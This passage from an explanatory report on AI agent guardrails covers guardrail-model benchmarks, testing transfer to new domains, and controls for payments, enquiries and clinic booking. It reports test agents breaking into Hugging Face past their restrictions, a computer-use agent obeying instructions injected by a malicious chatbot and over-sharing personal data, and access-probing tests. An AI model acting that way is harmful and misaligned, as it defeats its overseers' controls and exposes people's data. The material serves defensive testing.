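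The PolicyGuardBench results for models that were not trained on it support this explanation. Llama 3.3, a large general model, judged 90.5 per cent of the pairs correctly when given the rule and the record, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged 89.8 per cent correctly. PolicyGuard-4B scored 90.1 per cent, while the small model it was built from scored 69.0. Training seems to have given the small model a skill that larger ones already had. The practical benefit of PolicyGuard-4B is speed, since it takes 22.5 milliseconds per case and Llama 3.3 takes 305.

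*LPG* (2026) tests this more directly, using a guardrail model that reads policies and was not trained on PolicyGuardBench. The model's F1 on that benchmark was 77.9, well above the 59.5 for reporting a violation every time but about 10 points below PolicyGuard-4B. Models tied to a fixed list of harms did much worse when the policy changed. DynaGuard, another model that reads policies, scored 77.0 in the same comparison. Pham and colleagues measured only 59.3 for a DynaGuard model of the same size on the same benchmark, so differences in set-up can evidently matter as much as differences between models.

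A guardrail model may not fully follow a new policy just because the policy is in its prompt. Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, found that Llama Guard and ShieldGemma overfit the policies they saw in training. The models had partly learned to give the same answers even when a deployer replaced the policy text. A model with 1 billion parameters, trained on varied policies, did at least as well on new policies as existing guardrails with 8 billion.

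*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) gives an extreme example from image filtering. It describes models each trained under one of five policies, from very permissive to very strict. A model trained only on the most permissive policy learned to call every image safe and scored zero under the other four.

The explanation therefore requires that the model has learned to use the policy text and can predict what the proposed action will do. The second condition was the difficulty on unfamiliar websites. Liu and colleagues tested the first condition for chat, but the full explanation is still inferred from experiments with different models and tasks. It suggests that a deployer could ask a vendor whether the model takes a policy as input at all, and how many different policies it was trained on.

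### Measuring transfer on the deployer's own cases

A deployer can measure transfer by testing the guardrail model on a mix of past actions and realistic harmful ones, as already suggested for the invoice agent's reviewer. The cases should be in exactly the format the model will receive. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business, labelled its cases by running each tool call in a working test environment and using the recorded outcome to help determine whether the call broke the policy. A company could likewise send a "release batch" request to a copy of its payment system and use the outcome to help label the case. *AgentPolicyForge* also kept 254 scenarios separate from the 698 used for training and had people review the resulting test cases.

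Two people should label a sample independently. If they agree on only 90 per cent of cases, the policy is probably unclear, and the test can't distinguish a guardrail model that is 92 per cent accurate from one that is 95 per cent accurate.

The deployer can test whether the model uses the policy by presenting the same action under two policies. Suppose the agent proposes a £600 software renewal that no manager has approved. The model should block it if the policy requires a manager's approval for every renewal, and allow it if the policy lets clerks renew software for up to £1,000. A model that ignores the policy gives the same answer both times, so it gets one answer in each pair right but never both. The deployer should therefore count a pair as correct only if both answers are right. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) uses the same idea to train image filters, with 1,908 pairs in which one policy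 blocks an image and the other permits it.

It also helps to change one thing at a time. For a guardrail model that already works on invoices, the tests might be:

| What changes | Test | Likely remedy if the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The same payments under a different approval rule | Clearer policy text, or a model trained on varied policies |
| Format | The same payments as recorded by a new harness | Convert the records to the old format |
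| Tools | The same payments through another payment system | Describe what each request does, or show its effect |
| Domain | Customer refunds instead of invoices | Collect examples from the new domain and retrain or replace the model |

A deployer that doesn't train the model can still run a held-out test, because it writes the model's instructions. It can refine them on invoices, stop changing them, and then measure the results on refunds. If it changes the instructions later, it needs new refund cases to test them.

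The deployer should also run a general model with the same policy for comparison. If the general model does as well, the specialised one may be worth buying only for its speed or price. Small samples can detect only large differences between domains. If the guardrail model misses 10 of 100 harmful invoice payments and 20 of 100 harmful refunds, the true miss rates could differ by almost nothing or by as much as 20 percentage points. A hundred cases per domain are enough to detect drops as large as those in finance or on ATBench, but detecting a drop of 2 or 3 points would take several thousand.

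## Which guardrail patterns carry over between domains

Most guardrails don't involve a trained model, and some of these are easier to reuse than a trained model is. Suppose a hospital group's IT department has run a coding agent for a year without serious trouble. Now the accounts office wants an agent to pay suppliers, the enquiries desk wants one to answer the public, and the clinics want one to book appointments. The IT department has built agent identities, sandboxes, logs, approval screens and a large set of tests, and the group needs to know how much of this it can copy.

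### Mechanism, settings and content

A guardrail can be split into three parts. The mechanism is how it works, such as software that refuses any payment above a limit. The settings are the values people choose, such as a limit of £2,000. The content is the guardrail's knowledge of the field, such as which documents prove that a supplier has delivered.

Uber's guardrail for customer-facing agents has a mechanism, a setting and content. The mechanism compares each message with a list of requests the agent should handle and a list of those it should refuse. One setting determines whether the guardrail also refuses harmless questions outside the agent's job, such as a medical question to a ride-booking assistant. The lists are the content, and Pal and colleagues build them separately for each agent. A language model drafts the list of permitted requests from the agent's code, tools and product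 requirements, and real requests that the draft missed are added later.

This guardrail caught 93.5 per cent of out-of-scope requests on Uber's own benchmark, compared with 57.3 per cent for a generic one. The lists probably explain much of the difference, because a generic guardrail has little information about a particular agent's job.

The table sorts the main guardrails by how much of each the hospital group could copy from its coding agent.

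| Group | Guardrail | What the group can copy | What it has to redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost unchanged | Own identity | The system that issues identities | The agent's name and owner |
| Almost unchanged | Short-lived credentials | The token system | The permissions for each task |
| Almost unchanged | Isolation | The sandbox and network controls | The files and destinations the agent needs |
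| Almost unchanged | Logging | The record format and protected storage | What to leave out, and how long to keep the rest |
| Almost unchanged | Stop and revoke | The switches | Which queues and services to freeze |
| New settings | Spending and volume limits | The software that compares and refuses | The figures and units |
| New settings | Approval thresholds | The approval screen and the check that requester and approver differ | Which actions need approval, and who is qualified to give it |
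| New settings | Allow lists | The gateway that blocks everything else | The entries |
| New settings | A reader without tools for outside text | The division between the two models | The format in which the reader may answer |
| New settings | Staged rollout | The order of the stages | The evidence needed for each one |
| Rebuild | Rules and harm lists | The software that applies them | The rules |
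| Rebuild | Guardrail model | The software around it | The policy text, and a test on new cases, since accuracy can fall sharply in a new domain |
| Rebuild | Test cases | The method | The cases and the correct answers |
| Rebuild | Recovery procedures | The division of roles | Nearly every step |

### Guardrails that carry over almost unchanged

Identities, credentials, sandboxes, logs and stop switches work the same way whatever the agent is for. A payment system and a patient records system can check the same kind of token, and a revoked token fails in both. Khoo and colleagues make a related argument for attaching controls to capabilities, because tools are so numerous and change so fast that separate rules for each would soon be obsolete and inconsistent.

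The stop switch works as well on a booking agent as on a coding agent, but copying it can go wrong if the clinics don't have staff ready to take over urgent referrals before anyone uses it.

IMDA recommends refusing an action by default when no approver is available. This is safe for a payment or a code release, but refusing an urgent appointment is itself harmful, so that request should go to the staff on duty.

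### What US banks changed after the Hugging Face incident

In one real case, guardrails moved from one domain to another. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, several large and mid-sized US banks set up teams to study how the models had got past their restrictions and whether the banks' own systems had similar weaknesses. No bank had suffered such an incident. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, whereas banks use theirs for work such as payments and wealth management.

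Four of Reuters' sources said banks are limiting what their internal agents can access and separating them from critical systems. Four also described reviews of "kill switches" that disconnect a faulty agent and identify any processes it has started. According to two sources, banks are restricting agents' credentials and keeping test environments separate from their everyday systems. Banks are also keeping passwords and activity records out of agents' reach, and studying how to detect an agent that uses an employee's login.

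All of these belong to the first group in the table. The banks also needed new settings for their limits on how long an agent can keep working and how much it can do. Their backup plans are specific to banking. One source said banks are testing other ways to process loans, detect fraud and review suspected financial crime if an agent has to stop. OpenAI's experience offers little help with these plans, because it could pause a test without delaying a loan.

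The Reuters report is good evidence that banks' security staff consider these guardrails transferable, but much weaker evidence that the guardrails work in banks. The sources are anonymous, several details come from only one of them, and Reuters doesn't say how many banks made each change or what the results were. Some of the controls already existed, and the banks tested or extended them.

Written instructions alone may not prevent unwanted actions. One source drew this lesson from this incident, but the incident is poor evidence for it because OpenAI had left out the standing instructions that its products use.

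The banks studied a break-in, so they copied protections against break-ins. The report does not cover an agent that uses valid credentials to pay the wrong supplier. To prevent such payments, a bank needs its own rules about orders, deliveries and commitments, which OpenAI's test environment did not need.

### Guardrails that need new settings

Limits, approval thresholds and allow lists depend on values that only people in the field can choose well. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, for example, can read files without approval by default, according to IMDA. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, and approval to run a particular command can last permanently for that project. Teams can relax these settings for a documentation site and tighten them for a project that contains live passwords.

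These defaults are reasonable for code, where reading a file is usually the safest thing an agent can do. At a clinic, the same defaults would let the booking agent open any patient's record, and opening the wrong one may itself breach privacy. The group could keep the approval software but would have to change which actions it treats as harmless.

Settings may also have to change within one company. Stability Solutions, which builds systems for verifying data, runs 26 agents internally and gives them as much company information as possible. For Howard, its first public-facing agent, it created a separate memory containing only selected data. Employees read every message from outsiders before Howard receives it.

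The human check is very strict, and an enquiries desk with 1,000 messages a day could hardly adopt it. Stability expects to drop it as Howard improves. Restricting Howard to selected data is less secure than it looks, because the company's internal agents select the data and one could include something confidential by mistake. The hospital group should have a person approve the selection.

Staged rollouts carry over in much the same way. In the second phase of its coding assistant rollout, GovTech extends the assistants from its own developers to those in other agencies, and later to outside contractors. Connections to external tools start with Figma, a design program, with others such as GitLab to follow. The clinics could also start with a small group and few tools, but they would have to decide for themselves which tasks are low risk, perhaps reminders for routine eye tests.

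To avoid starting from scratch with every agent, the pharmaceutical company MSD sorts agents into five levels of agency, based on factors such as what an agent may do, what data it uses and how closely people oversee it. Agents at the lowest levels get a quick review, and those at the middle levels get an impact assessment. The highest levels require software that enforces policy while the agent runs, but MSD is still putting that software in place.

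A scheme like this works across departments because its questions cover access and oversight. For the same reason, it could place an agent that books clinic appointments on the same level as one that books meeting rooms. The group should add a question about how a mistake by the agent would affect people.

Changing a guardrail's settings for a new domain isn't always enough. A daily limit on sending diagnoses could still let the clinics' agent disclose one wrongly, and even one is unacceptable, so the agent should not have permission to send diagnoses at all.

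### Guardrails to rebuild

Content rules, harm lists and test cases record knowledge of a particular field, so even good tests for the coding agent contain nothing about patients.

Google and three Singapore government agencies showed how much test cases differ even for the same kind of agent. They tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. One task was to help citizens apply for social assistance, and the testers checked whether the agent left out personal details that the application didn't need. It included them in a significant number of cases. Its reasoning showed that it sometimes judged the details relevant or assumed it should pass on everything it had.

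Another job was to test the safety of chatbots, so the testers built a malicious chatbot that put instructions in its replies. In some cases the agent followed them and opened whatever web address the chatbot named. Neither test would have revealed the problem the other found. IMDA gives no failure rates, so the tests are more useful for designing new tests than for measuring risk.

Documents can go out of date in ways that only specialists would notice. The Singapore company Cyber Sierra built an agent that answers security questionnaires for a financial institution. Early versions relied on expired policies, or on old questionnaires based on expired policies. The team solved this by recording each document's version, expiry date and connections to other documents, so that the agent receives only current ones. The hospital group could use the same software to filter its referral guidelines,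 but a clinician would have to decide which are still valid.

Recovery procedures need to be rebuilt for each domain because the damage differs. Restoring the previous version of a program can undo a bad code change, but a payment sent to the wrong supplier has to be recovered from that supplier.

Some guardrail content carries over between domains. A rule against sending passwords outside the organisation applies everywhere, and filters for violent or racist messages are useful in most fields. Test methods carry over too. Knovel Engineering tested an internal agent at the property company City Developments with seven user accounts across four areas of the business. The testers logged in with an account limited to one area, such as property, and asked increasingly indirect questions about information from another, such as a hotel's revenue. They then compared the answers with those given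 to an authorised account.

They also gave the agent partly correct versions of its own instructions to see whether its helpfulness would lead it to fill in the missing parts. The hospital group could run the same test with a receptionist's, a nurse's and an accountant's login, but it would need new questions and people who know what each role may see.

### Five features that decide how much carries over

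The group can predict many of these problems by looking at five features of the new domain:

- **Whether effects can be undone.** If they can, a check afterwards may be enough. Otherwise the check has to come first.
- **Whether errors show quickly.** Backups and delays help only if someone notices the error before they expire.
- **Whether outsiders can supply input.** If they can, some will try many wordings until one works, so good behaviour among employees proves little.
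- **What the law requires.** A law may fix a setting, such as how long to keep logs, or require human oversight.
- **How fast decisions must be made.** A person can't approve each action if the answer is due within seconds.

| | Coding | Supplier payments | Public enquiries | Clinic appointments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can effects be undone? | Usually, before release | Only if the recipient returns the money | Rarely, once someone has acted on the reply | The booking can, but not the lost time |
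| Do errors show quickly? | Often within minutes, through tests | Within days or weeks, when staff check the accounts | When someone complains, but few people report mistakes in their favour | Sometimes never |
| Can outsiders supply input? | Yes, through downloaded software and web pages | Yes, through invoices and emails | Yes, in every message | Yes, through referrals and patients' messages |
| What law matters most? | General security and contract law | Law on payments, fraud and accounts | Consumer and privacy law | Health privacy law, and medical device law if the agent gives clinical advice |
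| How fast must decisions be? | Hours or days | Usually days | Seconds | Minutes in urgent cases |

Coding is the most forgiving of the four domains on most of these features, until the code is released or the agent gets access to live systems. A year of safe coding is therefore weak evidence that the same guardrails will be enough elsewhere.

### Moving the coding agent's guardrails to payments

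The coding agent works in a sandbox on a copy of the code. Automated tests check each change, a colleague reviews it before release, and the team can restore the previous version if something breaks. GovTech found that such a sandbox can also reduce the number of approvals an agent needs. The agent can run some commands there without asking each time because they affect little outside the sandbox.

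The accounts office can use the same sandbox for any scripts its agent runs, but payments take effect at the bank, outside the sandbox, so unusual ones still need approval. The review step carries over more easily, because the rule that nobody approves their own request works for payments as well as code.

Tests lose much of their value when carried over from coding to accounts. A coding agent's tests can show before release whether a change does what it should. The accounts office can rehearse a payment in a copy of its system and confirm that the right amount would go to the right account, but this can't show whether the invoice is genuine or the goods arrived. For that, the office still needs the payment rule described earlier.

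The IT department could restore old code when something went wrong, but a payment can't be undone that way once it has been sent, so limits have to provide much of the protection that restoring code did.

The payroll agent at Terminal 3 suggests another useful guardrail, which is to withhold sensitive data from the agent. Employees' salaries and bank details stay in secure hardware. The agent gets only reference numbers and general reasons why a claim needs attention, so it can't reveal a salary even if someone manipulates it. This suits payroll because ordinary software can do most of the calculations using formulas. It would be harder for an agent that has to read a supplier's complaint about a disputed bill.

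### Moving them to the enquiries desk

Isolation largely fails for an agent that writes to the public, because its replies have to be allowed out of the sandbox. By limiting other outgoing connections, the sandbox can still stop the enquiries agent from attacking the hospital's network, but it can't stop the agent from telling a patient to eat before an operation that requires fasting.

The better protection is to limit what the agent can read and say. If it can read only public information, it can't disclose a patient's record. For clinical questions, it could choose from answers that medical staff have written, as in the action-selector design described earlier. A check on outgoing messages, like Uber's, could catch some of the remaining mistakes.

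Limits here need to cover the number of refunds per day as well as the size of each one. Suppose the agent can refund parking charges of up to £20. A visitor finds a wording that always gets a refund and posts it online, and 1,000 people use it to claim £20 each. Every refund is within the limit, but the hospital loses £20,000. If the desk normally refunds 15 visitors a day, a cap of 25 would limit the loss to £500 a day. Further claims, including some genuine ones, would wait for a person to review them.

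IMDA also advises organisations to tell people at the start that they are dealing with an agent, and to give them a human contact. Rajah & Tann report that Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, gives its own staff this notice when they use its agents through Slack or Microsoft Teams. At an enquiries desk, a human contact would be a practical safeguard, because complaints may be the quickest way to discover a wrong answer.

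### Moving them to clinic appointments

IMDA gives scheduling meetings as an example of an easily reversible agent action, since the agent can reschedule them. Elsewhere, it notes that a wrong medical appointment may affect a patient's health. In both cases the agent changes a calendar entry, so a guardrail based only on the technical action would treat them alike.

Errors in clinics can also stay hidden. If the clinics receive 40 urgent referrals a week and the agent files 1 in 100 as routine, about 21 patients a year would wait too long. The coding agent's tests and alerts would miss these errors because each booking would be technically valid, and the patients might assume the wait was normal.

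The accounts office is a better model for the clinics. It compares payments with orders, and the clinics could similarly compare each day's urgent referrals with the urgent appointments booked, and look into any that don't match. The list of referrals has to come from the system that received them, since the agent's own list would repeat its mistake. A useful source of guardrails for a new domain is the existing domain with the most similar failures, which may not be the one with the most experience of agents.

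The clinics could also adapt Terminal 3's separation of data. To find a slot, the agent needs a patient number, the type of clinic and the latest acceptable date. Ordinary software could add the name and address when it prints the appointment letter. The agent would rarely need the diagnosis, but someone would first have to work out those three details from the referral letter.

Restoring the calendar from a backup doesn't undo a patient's six-week delay. If the agent sends a letter to the wrong person, the hospital has to tell the patient and try to recover the letter. Under EU and UK data protection law, it usually also has to report the breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning about it. The IT department's instructions for restoring old code don't cover these steps.

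### Robots and other physical systems

Singapore's framework mentions controlling devices as something an agent's tools may do, so its general advice on permissions, approvals and gradual rollout also applies to physical machines. But a robot's deployer shouldn't expect specific safety rules in it. Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems* describes version 1.5 as adding rules for autonomous systems in physical spaces, although IMDA's own list of changes includes no such extension.

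The transport and delivery company Grab is testing autonomous vehicles and delivery robots in Singapore's Punggol district. Its chief technology officer describes simulations, then tests on closed and open courses, then deployment starting with a few machines. This sequence is a staged rollout with new evidence for each stage. The government also plans a testbed for autonomous robots in the district, due to open later in 2026 according to JTC's *Singapore Government and 8 industry leaders to research, test and deploy physical* (2026).

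A stop switch needs the most thought when it is carried over from coding agents to vehicles, because stopping a vehicle in the middle of a junction may cause a crash, while stopping a coding agent leaves a file half written. The vehicle needs a safe way to stop that works without the agent, such as separate software that pulls it over. Nobody can undo a collision, so the organisation needs evidence that the vehicle is safe before it goes on the street.

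Singapore's guidance may soon change. In October, the government said it was reviewing its frameworks to account for more autonomous agents, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026).

### Legal duties by domain

Legal duties can depend on who deploys an agent, what it is for or what data it handles, so two agents with identical software may face different rules.

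Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, issued guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026. They cover AI agents and apply to all financial institutions. A hospital that uses an agent to pay suppliers isn't a financial institution, so the guidelines would apply to its bank but not to the hospital. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the requirements for oversight and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027, and those for controls over an AI system's life cycle on 7 October 2028.

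Financial firms can also draw on more specific material. In March, MAS published a handbook with case studies, developed with a consortium of 24 firms. In July, it published the white paper *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* with banks and technology companies, on controlling financial agents while they run. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes the white paper as a proposed framework developed by the industry, so it does not impose legal duties.

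The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems mainly according to their use. Its list of high-risk uses includes ranking job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and triaging emergency patients. It doesn't include ordinary coding, paying invoices or booking routine appointments. An agent that ranks candidates, as X0PA's do, would therefore face stricter rules in the EU than one that pays large sums to suppliers.

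Under the Act, the deployer of a high-risk system must:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to exercise it;
- monitor the system, and if it appears to present a serious risk, suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities;
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

Under the EU's log-retention duties, an IT department that deletes its coding agent's logs after 30 days could not copy that setting to a recruitment agent. The EU has postponed these duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the law and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

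US medical device law classifies software by its function. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software for administrative support, such as scheduling and billing, from the definition of a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't regulate an agent as a device if it only books appointments. Software that analyses a patient's data and recommends a treatment may well count as a device. Health privacy law applies to both kinds of software.

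An agent could cross that line through a small update. If the clinics let the booking agent advise patients on how soon they need to be seen, its permissions and data access might not change, but it would now be making a clinical judgement. IMDA lists changes in business context and legal requirements among the triggers for a new review. The clinics should treat any change in the kind of advice the agent gives as such a trigger, and involve a lawyer as well as the IT department.
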